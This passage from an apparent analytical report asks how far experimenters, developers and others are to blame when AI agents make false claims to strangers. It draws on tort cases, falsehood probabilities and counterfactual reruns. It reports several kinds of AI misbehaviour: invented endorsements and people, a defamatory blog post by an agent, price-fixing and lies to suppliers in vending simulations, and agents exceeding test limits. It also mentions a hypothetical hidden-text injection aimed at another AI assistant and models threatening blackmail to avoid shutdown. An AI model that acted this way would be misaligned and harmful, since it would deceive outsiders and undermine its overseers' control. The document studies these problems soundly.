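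The Act's two research exemptions may not cover experimenters. One exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A shop that sells mugs to the public would struggle to meet that condition, and an experiment that relies on an ordinary commercial model might too. The other exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions. A lawyer could argue that an experiment run out of curiosity is not such testing, because the Act defines real-world testing partly by its aim of checking whether a system meets the Act's requirements. But an agent that is already writing to strangers looks very much like a system in service.

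The consequences of losing the exemption depend on what the agent does. Systems used to select job applicants count as high-risk, and the Act's rules on testing high-risk systems in the real world require an approved plan and, as a rule, the participants' informed consent. An agent that interviewed applicants as Luna did would be high-risk if it were used in Europe. For an agent that emails charities, the main duty falls on the provider, who must design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, but the Act doesn't require the agent's emails to be true.

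### Making sure that somebody pays

The main objection to dividing blame is that everyone may end up paying nothing. When Mrs Okafor asks for her £300, Ines replies that the testing firm left the restriction off. The firm says it had nothing to do with Karen Lowe. The scaffold builder gave its software away under a licence that disclaims all liability, and the developer tells customers in its terms to check the model's output. Each reply has some truth in it, and hiring a lawyer to sort them out would cost more than £300.

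Joint liability deals with most of this. The victim can claim the whole loss from any liable party, which can recover contributions from the others. Mrs Okafor could claim the £300 from Ines's university, which might recover £120 from the testing firm, £60 from the scaffold builder and £30 from the developer. If the testing firm has gone bankrupt, the university loses that £120. This is fairer than Mrs Okafor losing it, because the university chose the firm and she had never heard of it.

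The European Commission's Expert Group proposes something similar for cases where several parties supply parts of one "commercial and technological unit". If the victim can show that some part caused the damage but not which one, all the parties should be jointly liable. Ines's agent fits this description fairly well, although a developer with thousands of customers could say that it wasn't meaningfully cooperating with her.

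Developers could also complain that joint liability makes the richest party pay for everyone. If Ines were a student with no money, a developer that bore a tenth of the blame might have to pay the whole £300, and after a few such cases it might refuse to supply students. But joint liability applies only to parties that are themselves liable, so under a fault rule a developer that had trained its model carefully and warned its customers would owe nothing. The law could also make victims claim from the experimenter or her insurer first, and from the others only if that fails.

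Contributions may be hard to collect. The university can't prove that the scaffold lost the charity's doubts unless somebody kept the earlier notes, and a developer's standard terms may rule out such claims. A researcher who clicked "I agree" can't negotiate over who will pay for mistakes, as a company like Meta can with its contractor. Ines's university might therefore pay nearly all of the £300 itself. That is hard on the university, but it could have read the terms before it started, while Mrs Okafor never saw them.

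## Whether a lie can be foreseen in kind when its content cannot

Nobody could have predicted that the agent would invent a treasurer called Karen Lowe, as anyone asked to contribute to Mrs Okafor's £300 could point out. But anyone who had read about Claudius's colleague Sarah, or the vending agent's pricing team, could have predicted that an agent might name a person who doesn't exist.

The Village's emails to charities also seem more or less predictable depending on how one describes them. Hardly anyone could have predicted that the agent would claim Heifer International had adopted its tool. It was much easier to predict that the agent would claim support it didn't have, and almost certain that it would say something false to a stranger. The experimenter's defenders will pick the most specific description and her critics the most general, so they can disagree about foreseeability while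 agreeing about everything the agent did.

A sensible standard is that a falsehood is foreseeable in kind if people could predict that type of event, though not its details. Requiring people to foresee the exact details would mean that no harm was ever foreseeable, because nobody can predict the time, place and victim of even an ordinary car crash. But if it were enough to foresee that something would go wrong, everything would be foreseeable.

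### How judges choose the description

Courts have long faced this problem in negligence cases, where a careless person may have to pay for the resulting harm. The leading cases concern fires and burns, and partly different rules apply to false statements that cost people money. But the judges' reasoning about foresight is also useful for judging blame.

In the 1921 case *Polemis*, dock workers carelessly let a board fall into a ship's hold. The board struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could have anticipated the spark, but the company that had hired the ship still had to pay because the fire was a direct result of the carelessness. Under that rule, a careless experimenter would be liable for any harm that resulted directly from the carelessness, even if nobody could have foreseen it.

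The Privy Council in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961) rejected the rule. The case is known as *The Wagon Mound*, after a ship that spilled furnace oil into a bay in New South Wales. The oil fouled a dock's slipways and later caught fire, which did far more damage. The trial judge had found that the defendants couldn't reasonably have known that this oil would burn when spread on water. The Privy Council held that they were not liable in negligence for the fire, because people are liable only for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The spill had also caused minor damage of a more ordinary sort, but that did not make the defendants liable for the fire.

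Two years later, the House of Lords in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) had to decide how different an event must be to count as a different kind. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had gone for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside. It fell down the hole and exploded, sending a flame about 30 feet into the air. The younger boy fell in and was severely burned. The experts agreed that no one would have expected an explosion.

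*Remoteness of Damages* reports that the boy's lawyer called the lamp a known source of danger that had caused a foreseeable type of accident. The Post Office accepted that minor burns were foreseeable, but argued that a thirty-foot flame differed in kind from anything one would expect of a small flame. The Lords decided for the boy. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and exploding was "too fine to warrant acceptance". Lord Reid said that a careless person is liable even if the damage is much greater in extent than anyone could have foreseen, and escapes liability only if the damage differs in kind from what was foreseeable.

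The Court of Appeal found a difference in kind in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). At a factory, someone accidentally knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of liquid cyanide at 800 degrees. Nobody was alarmed, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who had come in to deliver a message. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over 20 years. Only later experiments showed that extreme heat makes them release water, which turns to steam. Doughty's lawyer argued that a splash of hot liquid was foreseeable and that the eruption was just a bigger one. The judges disagreed, because a chemical change under the surface was "a new and unexpected factor".

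*Doughty* is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, since the danger in a splash and in an eruption is the same hot liquid. One difference is that in *Hughes*, a watchman at the manhole would have prevented both a small burn and an explosion. In *Doughty*, guarding against splashes only required stopping the cover from falling in hard, and it seems to have slid in without a splash. So two events are roughly of the same kind if a reasonable precaution against one would also guard against the other. By this standard, the false claims about Heifer, the invented teachers and the made-up player numbers are of the same kind, because someone checking the emails' facts could have caught any of them.

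American law reaches a similar result through Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. H2O's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, part of an open law casebook, explains that people are liable only for harm that results from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. In its example, a driver carelessly backs into a surgeon's parked car. The surgeon arrives late at her hospital, and a patient dies in the care of a less experienced doctor. The driver helped to cause the death, but the risk of delaying a surgeon is not what makes careless reversing wrongful. The US Supreme Court, quoted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, says that such limits exclude consequences that are "mere fortuity".

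Letting an agent email charities unchecked is careless because the agent may make things up, and the charities may believe the false claims or waste time on them. The false claims about Heifer are that sort of harm. If a charity worker tripped on the stairs while reading one of the emails, her fall would not be part of that risk, since a true email would have distracted her just as much.

If Ines had been careless in the case of the caretaker's open gate, Section 29 would make her liable for the stolen bicycle but not for the car that the thief rode into. She would be liable for the bicycle even though the theft was a crime. A judgment published by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024) recounts an appeal court's view that even a crime doesn't break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the foreseeable risks.

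But causing a foreseeable harm isn't always negligent, and Ines had tested her agent for months. The Post Office was at fault because its workmen left the manhole unguarded. No one had heard of an agent inventing an order from the fire brigade, but people knew that agents make up facts, so the care Ines took is a better defence than her surprise at the lie.

### Surprise at how far things went

Under Lord Reid's rule, experimenters cannot defend themselves by saying that they expected some trouble but not this much. AISI wrote that its agents had acted to "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It was explaining an incident, not defending itself in court, but as a legal defence the remark would fail unless the agents' actions also differed in kind from what AISI should have expected.

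Binksmith's surprise at the reaction to the Christmas emails was also about its extent. Sage had published Tekofsky's account of the earlier emails nearly five weeks before, so it could expect more messages to strangers, some of whom were bound to be annoyed. Rob Pike was angrier than Sage expected, but annoyance at an unwanted email is a foreseeable kind of reaction.

Tekofsky's post was mainly a warning about false claims, and the email to Pike contained no false claims about his achievements. Sage could fairly say that the post presented the earlier emails as funny and mentioned no complaints. But the post also made clear that hundreds of messages had been addressed to people who hadn't asked for them.

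### The chance of at least one falsehood

An experimenter can estimate the risk of a falsehood without guessing its content. Let p be the chance that any one message contains a falsehood, so the chance that it contains none is 1 − p. If the messages are independent, meaning that a falsehood in one makes a falsehood in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that n messages are all free of falsehoods is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one falsehood is therefore:

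1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent gets one message in a hundred wrong, the chance of at least one falsehood in 300 messages is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). The Village's agents tried to send about that many in two weeks. Even with 69 messages, a falsehood is slightly more likely than not.

If a much less reliable agent, with p = 0.5, sends ten messages, the chance that all ten are true is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024, so the chance of at least one falsehood is about 99.9%. This agent would still be somewhat more accurate than those in the Village, since most of their emails contained errors.

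An experimenter who knows that her agent is 99% reliable and plans to let it send 300 emails should expect about three false ones, even though any single email is unlikely to be false. She should decide beforehand what to do about the false ones.

### When one mistake leads to another

The formula assumes independence, but agents that share notes aren't independent. After Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had validated the tool, the claim kept reappearing in their emails.

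Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent sends 300 true emails in 99 projects out of 100, but in the other a false claim gets into its notes at the start and all 300 emails repeat it. Any given email still has a 1% chance of being false, and the average is still three false emails per project. But the chance that a project produces any falsehood is now 1%, instead of the 95% it would be if errors were independent. The experimenter will probably see no problem, but if she does, it will be 300 false emails, a hundred times the average.

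Real agents fall between these extremes. Tekofsky found that Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 4.5 independently made up roughly the same claims about Heifer. So agents can make similar mistakes without copying each other's wording, perhaps because they share a developer or have read the same notes.

The value of p can also change during a run. Most of the Claude agents would have seemed reliable to an experimenter who had read only their first five emails about the puzzle game. Past behaviour on other tasks can mislead her too. Sonnet 3.7 had seemed the most truthful agent in the Village until it started writing these emails.

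When errors are correlated, an experimenter has a slightly better excuse for being surprised by them in one short run, because the run might well have gone perfectly. But she loses that excuse once she has seen a false claim spread through her agents' notes, because she knows the next one could reach dozens of people before anyone notices.

### What other people had reported

By early 2026, experimenters could draw on evidence from other people's agents. In Shapira and colleagues' two-week trial, agents sometimes falsely reported that they had finished a task, such as deleting confidential information that was still accessible. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone or hid what it had done.

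A much larger collection comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases in which an AI system pursued aims its user or developer didn't intend, or concealed what it was doing. They collected about 3.4 million posts on X that mentioned AI, matched certain keywords and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model reduced these to 183,420 possible reports, and a second scored each from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

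Many of these cases involved claims about work that never happened. For months, xAI's model Grok told a user that human teams were reviewing his suggested edits to an online encyclopedia, and gave him ticket numbers and waiting times. There was no such review. Another agent was asked by its user to start Claude Opus, failed to do so, and pretended to be Opus for seven hours.

The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, while the number of possible reports grew only by a factor of 1.7. Shaffer Shane and colleagues can't calculate a rate, because they don't know how many conversations took place without an incident. More people may have been using agents, or users may have become quicker to post screenshots. The study therefore doesn't support the Common Dreams (2026) report that AI systems were "scheming" nearly five times as often.

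The sample has other limits. X has many technology enthusiasts, dramatic incidents are more likely to get posted, and employees often can't share what happens at work. Some screenshots may be fake. About three quarters of the incidents received a 5, the lowest score that counted, and it is often unclear whether the agent was concealing something or malfunctioning. The researchers also tried to exclude experiments, and most of the people deceived were the agents' own users, not outsiders.

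The lack of a rate matters less for foreseeability than it would for insurance. Even if half of the 698 reports were wrong, several hundred would remain, enough to show that agents invent results and claim to have done things they haven't. Sage couldn't have read the study before Christmas 2025, but it could have learned from its own emails. AISI could have read the study before its test in July 2026.

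### Measuring honesty under pressure

An experimenter can also look up how honest a model is in tests. One test, MASK, uses more than 1,500 examples to compare a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers without that pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six types of pressure. An agent working from faulty notes can face three of them in one afternoon: a request to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, a chance to repeat an earlier lie, and a temptation to invent statistics.

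Measured honesty varies widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scores its own model at about 45% for honesty, similar to most of the others it tested, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Meta's Llama-3.3-70B was honest in 53.6% of cases, and adjusting the model's internal signals as it wrote raised this to 81.2%. In one experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), about 83% yielded to pressure, and larger or more capable models were not reliably more honest.

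Using these scores as values of p would be a mistake. MASK is designed to push models to lie, often more strongly than a request to promote a website would, and it usually scores a single answer rather than weeks of work. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won a game that required deceiving other players over many steps. It found no statistically significant relationship, though 12 models are too few to rule one out. Many of the models with published scores are also older than those experimenters now use, and newer ones may do better.

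The scores show that models often contradict what they otherwise appear to believe, and that some do so far more than others. An experimenter who picks a model without checking can't easily claim that its dishonesty was unforeseeable. To estimate p for her agent, she needs to test it on the task she has in mind.

### A kind of act nobody had seen

*Doughty* suggests what a sound defence based on surprise would look like. Suppose nobody has yet known an agent to plant instructions for other people's AI systems, and Ines's agent is trying to book a hall that another group has already reserved. Ines knows that agents make things up, so Tom checks every fact in the agent's emails before they go out. The agent writes the manager an entirely accurate email, but hides an instruction in white letters on the white background. It tells the manager's AI assistant to cancel the other booking, and the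 assistant does so.

Tom took the obvious precaution against lies, but it couldn't have helped, because the email contained no lie. Blaming Ines for everything unexpected because agents often do unexpected things would amount to strict liability. A critic might reply that everyone knows agents sometimes use improper means. The trial judge in *Doughty* made a similar argument, that the factory had to keep out anything that could explode in great heat because some substances were known to do so. Lord Justice Diplock objected that this would make the factory liable however careful it had been.

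Such a defence doesn't last long. Once the experiments had shown why the cover caused an eruption, a factory that went on using such covers could no longer plead ignorance. Ines could hardly use the defence today, because AISI has reported that one of its agents tried to plant instructions for other AI systems. But if the first experimenter to see a new kind of harm doesn't report it, the next one can still be honestly surprised.

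It is less clear whether AISI could have used this defence itself. It said it had never before seen agents use social engineering (manipulating people to get around security) against real people. Its agents also left public messages offering to work with other agents, which most testers could hardly have listed in advance. But the attempt to pressure a volunteer into accepting code had a precedent. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had tried to get its code into Matplotlib by shaming him, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave this the highest score of any incident in their study. They also describe an agent that published malicious packages in a public code library.

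AISI had funded the study through its Challenge Fund, though the people who ran the July test may not have read it. Interference with outsiders had happened before, even though the false identities were new, and tighter limits on internet access would have guarded against both. The incident therefore looks more like *Hughes* than *Doughty*, at least for the attack on the volunteer.

### Writing the forecast down first

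People usually argue about foreseeability after the harm, when everyone knows what to look for. As the Privy Council put it, "After the event even a fool is wise." An experimenter could avoid much of this hindsight by filing a forecast with someone independent, such as a university ethics office, before the run. She would list the kinds of harm she thinks possible, how likely each one is, and how many outsiders she expects the agent to contact. Afterwards, someone outside the project would compare the logs with the forecast.

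Suppose Ines gives a 10% chance that her agent will make a false claim to an outsider, while two independent forecasters who have read the same plan each say 90%. The agent then makes one. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. Lower is better, and Ines scores 0.81 while the others score 0.01. One poor score may be bad luck, but she can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen a false claim. If neither she nor the others had listed anything like it, her surprise would be much more convincing.

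The forecast has to be specific enough to score. A reader can check the logs for "a false claim that an organisation supports the project", but "unexpected behaviour" could cover anything. Experimenters may list as few risks as possible if they fear that a court will hold the list against them. Independent forecasters help because an experimenter who left out a risk couldn't claim that no one foresaw it if the forecasters had listed it. It would also be fair to treat an experimenter who wrote down a 5% risk and took sensible precautions more leniently than one who never thought about it.

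Researchers in other fields often preregister studies by recording their plans before they collect data. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) applies this practice to measurements of alignment, or how far AI systems behave as people intend. Experimenters would extend it further by preregistering forecasts of harm to the people an agent may deal with.

A trial run can supply some of the numbers. If an agent writes 300 test emails without a falsehood, p is probably below 1%, because if p were 1%, the chance of seeing no falsehoods would be only about 5%. This again assumes that the emails are independent. If they all come from one session with the same notes, the experimenter learns little more from them than from a single test, so she should spread them over many sessions.

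Past cases could be tested in a similar way. Forecasters who had never heard of the Christmas emails could read Tekofsky's November post and then predict what the same agents would do if told to "do random acts of kindness". If most expected unwanted emails to strangers, Sage could hardly call those emails unforeseeable. If almost none did, Sage's critics would have to consider whether the emails seem predictable only in hindsight.

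## How far personas, goals and incentives cause the lies

A forecast can show whether an experimenter expected her agent to mislead people, but not whether her choices made this more likely. She usually chooses the agent's personality, its goal and what it stands to lose if it fails. If those choices turn a fairly honest model into one that makes things up every day, she has increased the risk to strangers as well as exposing them to it. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh is a good case to examine because its operator later published its instructions.

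### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The operator, who has stayed anonymous, set up the agent MJ Rathbun as what he called "a kind of social experiment". It was supposed to find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software and submit the fixes. He ran it in OpenClaw, on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and told it to blog frequently so he could read about its work instead of getting messages.

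In February 2026 the agent submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, and Shambaugh turned it down. Matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a person who understands the code. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it.

The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words. Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had gone through his past contributions looking for hypocrisy and searched the internet for personal information. The post accused him of prejudice and claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". Much of this was guesswork about his motives, but Shambaugh says the agent also presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed lessons it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable".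 It later apologised but left the attack online.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February and lists the deployer as unknown.

The operator came forward about a week later. He apologised and said he had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. (His statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but the sentences around them suggest that he left out a "not".) When the agent told him about comments on its work, he usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the angry reaction to its post, he told it to "act more professional". He kept it running for six days after the attack and, as Shambaugh points out, did not explain why.

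### A persona file in plain English

A persona file contains the standing instructions that give an agent its name, character and values. OpenClaw's is called SOUL.md, and the agent reads it at the start of each session. The default version includes the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It also encourages the agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help.

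MJ Rathbun's version went further, describing the agent as important and as "a scientific programming God". It included instructions to have strong opinions, swear when it fit and support free speech, and one entry began "Don't stand down." Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it prohibited being an "asshole" and leaking private information; everything else was "fair game". It had no rule about checking claims about a person before publishing them.

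Shambaugh was surprised by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to misbehave usually have to trick it, for instance with elaborate role play or strings of odd characters. This operator's agent had only a description of a cocky programmer, and Shambaugh thinks the agent acted out the part.

That is plausible, but things other than the persona could also have contributed. If the operator hadn't told the agent to blog, it would probably have complained in the discussion on GitHub, where readers could see Shambaugh's reasons. If the operator had answered its questions, it might have asked him what to do about the rejection. Shambaugh estimates that OpenClaw's software has reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and nobody knows how many agents with equally boastful persona files have had code rejected and moved on to the next bug.

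It is also unclear who wrote the boastful lines. The file contained an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator says he can't tell when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech appeared. He had connected the agent early on to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and suspects that it picked up some of its character there. Shambaugh notes that the misspelling in "Your a scientific programming God!" looks human, while other lines read like a model's writing. If the agent added the worst lines, the operator's mistake was to let it edit its own personality and not reread the file. That seems less bad than writing them himself, though he could have opened the file at any time.

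Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator directing or approving it. In that case, the agent, the operator or both could have written the persona file. He gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack or foresaw and approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an agent.

The evidence that no human posed as the agent is stronger than the evidence that no one ordered the attack. GitHub records analysed by Shambaugh show the account active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack published eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept that up. But an operator could have typed "hit back at him" in a few seconds, and GitHub would have no record of the message. The agent later wrote that its operator gave guidance only after the incident, but this is weak evidence because the same comment claimed that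 the agent had deployed itself. The better evidence against an order is that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll were directing it.

If the operator ordered the attack, it was planned and the persona hardly matters. If he didn't, the persona, the blog, his curt replies and the rejected code may all have contributed, and one incident can't show how much each did.

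### Goals that reward a lie

False statements help to achieve some goals but not others. The AI Village's goal of doing random acts of kindness led an agent to write to Rob Pike, but inventing achievements for him wouldn't have made the email any kinder. An agent that has to make money can gain directly from deceiving a supplier.

Andon Labs tests this kind of goal in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent in the current version handles stock, prices, fees and negotiations with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. A model's score is its average result over five runs. The agent starts with $500, and its prompt tells it to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance.

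Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended its simulated year with about $8,017. According to Inc., it offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then reconsidered and decided to keep the money. Claude World reports that the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies when it reviewed the year. It also told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had bought from the supplier's competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%. In another negotiation, the model quoted competitors' prices for crisps, but those prices appear nowhere in the simulation's data.

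A goal of making money gives an agent a reason to tell lies like the claim of exclusivity, which made the agent money and which its own orders showed to be false. Such a goal doesn't explain well why Claudius invented a payment account, since that lie gained its shop nothing.

Opus 4.6's prompt may have contributed too. Someone who hears "do whatever it takes" at the start of a board game will take it as permission to bluff, and a model may treat a simulation the same way. The trade article *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says the models in a later run knew they were in one. But someone who deploys an agent in a real business may well write a prompt like that, so it is useful to know how a model responds to it.

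None of this establishes how much of the lying the goal caused. That would require running the same model with a softer instruction, such as "make a reasonable profit and deal honestly with everyone", and comparing the results. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* mentions a separate benchmark in which telling the agents not to use coercion reduced how far they escalated conflicts. This suggests that a short instruction can change how agents behave, though the instruction was about coercion, not lying.

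### Competition, threats and impossible requests

In Vending-Bench Arena, another version of the simulation, several agents run machines at the same location. According to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the lab's work for Anthropic, each agent's prompt includes information about its rivals and a threat to shut down the less profitable agents.

Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement there with all three of its competitors. It also steered them towards expensive suppliers and, as Futurism reports, denied this several simulated months later. In a later run with Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started the deception by persuading its rivals to accept a minimum price and then undercutting them. Opus 5 then broke 11 agreements, invented supplier bids and, according to TechRepublic, paid only $8.54 in refunds. It finished with a record average of $11,182.

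According to the trade article, agents behaved worse in the competitive version than when they ran a business alone, but it gives no rates. Even if it did, the comparison would not isolate the effect of pressure. The Arena adds competition, a threat and rivals all at once, and the rivals give an agent more parties to lie to and truces it could break. A cleaner test would keep the rivals and remove the threat, then count only lies to suppliers and customers, whom the agent deals with in both versions.

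Threats of shutdown can also affect how models behave outside vending machine experiments. Shambaugh recalls that in Anthropic's internal tests, models tried to avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal extramarital affairs. Anthropic called those scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. They show what a model might do under severe pressure, but few experimenters put their agents under that much pressure.

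A much more common kind of pressure is a request that the agent can't honestly fulfil. For example, when the vending agent had to name its imaginary pricing team, it could only admit that it had made the team up or make up more details. A misconfigured task may have created similar pressure in AISI's July test. An experimenter can relieve this pressure with little effort by telling the agent that "I don't know" and "I couldn't do it" are acceptable answers. Experimenters can easily test whether this reduces falsehoods much.

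### The same test with different models

Vending-Bench is more informative about models than about prompts, because Andon Labs has given much the same task to one model after another. The lab's *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all used deception, including lies about refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and the lab found none of the other misconduct.

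The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5, a later model, falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In some of the lab's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. That difference isn't conclusive, because a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to forming cartels.

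Still, the reports as a whole make it hard to attribute all the lies to the profit goal. Opus 4.8 had that goal too, and it didn't lie to its suppliers. It also earned less than earlier models, though not necessarily because it was honest. The lab's explanation is that on its highest setting, the model reasoned at such length that it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and so remembered things for less time. If lying isn't what makes an agent profitable, a developer can train an agent not to lie without making it worse at business.

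### The counterfactual test

To find out how much an experimenter's design contributed to an agent's lies, someone can rerun the same model with one part of the design changed. Everything else has to stay the same, including the scaffold, the tools and the messages the agent receives. A language model's output varies from run to run, so each version needs many runs. People who don't know which version they are reading then count the falsehoods.

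The test can start partway through a recorded incident, as in Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5. For MJ Rathbun, it would naturally start when Shambaugh's rejection arrived. One set of runs would use the operator's persona file, another the default file, and a third the operator's file without the instruction to blog. The reruns should take place in a closed copy of GitHub so that they don't produce new attacks on real people.

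Suppose Ines wants to know why her agent keeps lying to hall managers. Its persona file describes it as "the greatest negotiator alive", and its goal is to get a hall for free at any cost. She writes a neutral persona and a softer goal, which is to ask managers what they can offer and report their answers. She runs each of the four combinations of persona and goal 200 times on simulated managers, and counts the runs in which the agent tells a manager at least one falsehood.

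| Persona | Goal | Runs with a falsehood | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Softer | 8 of 200 | 4% |
| Boastful | Softer | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| Neutral | Free hall at any cost | 24 of 200 | 12% |
| Boastful | Free hall at any cost | 60 of 200 | 30% |

The boastful persona alone raises the rate by 6 percentage points and the harder goal alone by 8. Together they raise it by 26 points, nearly twice the sum of the two. Perhaps the goal gives the agent a reason to lie and the persona makes it less hesitant. If Ines had tested only the persona, with the softer goal, she would have thought it fairly harmless.

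Ines can also use the table to estimate whether her design choices caused a particular past lie. Her original design produced 60 runs with a falsehood, and the mildest design produced 8. At most 8 of the 60 would have occurred under both designs, so at least 52 happened only because of her choices. If her real agent has lied to a manager, there is therefore at least a 52 in 60 chance, or about 87%, that it wouldn't have done so under the mildest design. This assumes that the agent treats real managers the same way as simulated ones, which she can't be sure of.

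The experimenter needs many runs. With only five, the number Vending-Bench 2 uses for each model, an agent that lies in 30% of its runs would have about a one-in-six chance of not lying in any of them (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17).

### How the result affects blame

An experimenter bears more of the blame when her design makes an agent say false things more often, because she chose the design and could have changed it. Ines could have deleted "the greatest negotiator alive" in a few seconds without losing anything she needed. If she had run the test beforehand and kept the line anyway, she would deserve much more blame.

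An experimenter still has an excuse if nobody could reasonably have suspected that her wording would make the model less truthful. The operator of MJ Rathbun can partly claim this excuse, since his persona file never told the agent to be malicious and Shambaugh found the file ordinary. The excuse doesn't cover the six days after the attack, when he knew what the agent had done.

None of this removes the developer's responsibility. Suppose Ines repeats her original design with another company's model and finds falsehoods in 24 of 200 runs instead of 60. By the same reasoning as before, at least 36 of the 60, or 60%, wouldn't have happened with the other model. The design accounts for at least 87% of the falsehoods and the model for at least 60%. These add up to well over 100% because many of the falsehoods needed both the pushy design and a model that responded to it with falsehoods, so changing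 either would have prevented them. The percentages therefore can't be used to divide responsibility between Ines and the developer.

A persona is supposed to change how a model behaves, so a developer would have some grounds to reply that customers who ask for a ruthless negotiator get one. But a boastful character can still tell the truth, and people who buy a model expect it to stay honest when they give it an odd personality. The developer can also test thousands of personas more easily than an experimenter who writes one.

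The choice of comparison can also slant the result. If Ines compares her design with an even more aggressive one, hers will look like a precaution. If a critic compares it with one in which the agent may only send a fixed letter, nearly every falsehood will look like her doing. The fair comparison is with a design that a sensible experimenter could have used to learn the same thing. The fixed letter doesn't qualify for an experiment on how agents negotiate, because the agent wouldn't negotiate.

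### Falsehoods under ordinary instructions

Experimenters can object that agents also say false things when nobody has threatened them or given them a strange personality. Anthropic gave Claudius an ordinary shopkeeper's task, to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, and it still invented a colleague. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, it also promised refunds it never processed. The agent that made up a phone number for Apple's form was only trying to publish a breathing app.

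This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a sensible prompt guarantees an honest agent. It also shifts some blame to developers, who sell their models for ordinary business tasks and should expect customers to give ordinary business instructions. But the experimenter's design can still make a difference. Ines's agent sometimes lied even under the ordinary instructions of her mildest design, at a rate of 4%, and her original design raised that rate more than sevenfold.

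The reply probably works better for some falsehoods than for others. An agent that loses track of the facts will invent a colleague whether or not it has to make a profit, but one that lies about a rival's quote is probably trying to get a lower price. If that is right, rerunning Claudius or Opus 4.6 with a softer goal should greatly reduce the lies to suppliers and leave the imaginary colleagues about as common as before. If both kinds of falsehood fell equally, the goal would be doing more harm than it seems, perhaps by making agents careless about facts in general. If neither kind fell, experimenters could fairly say the fault lies mostly in the model or the scaffold.

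Reruns would also help assess Shambaugh's odds. If the agent attacked the reviewer in 10 of 100 reruns with the published persona file and in none with the default file, it would be more plausible that the file led to the attack without any order from the operator. If the agent stayed polite in every rerun, Shambaugh's 20% estimate that the operator directed the attack would begin to look low. For now such a test could only be approximate, because the operator switched between models from several companies, and no outsider knows which model wrote the post or what the persona file contained that night. The operator could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the agent's logs and the file's earlier versions, if he still has them.

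## Whether supervision could have stopped the harm in time

Ines's agent told hall managers something false in 4% of its runs even under her mildest instructions. A supervisor would therefore still have to catch some falsehoods after the instructions were carefully worded. Whether she can catch them in time depends on how soon harm follows the first warning sign. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking test of July 2026 is a good case because the institute has published when its agents acted and when its staff noticed.

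### Three days before the alert

AISI was comparing a new practice network with an older one. In both, an agent had to break into a simulated system and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The activity began on 25 July.

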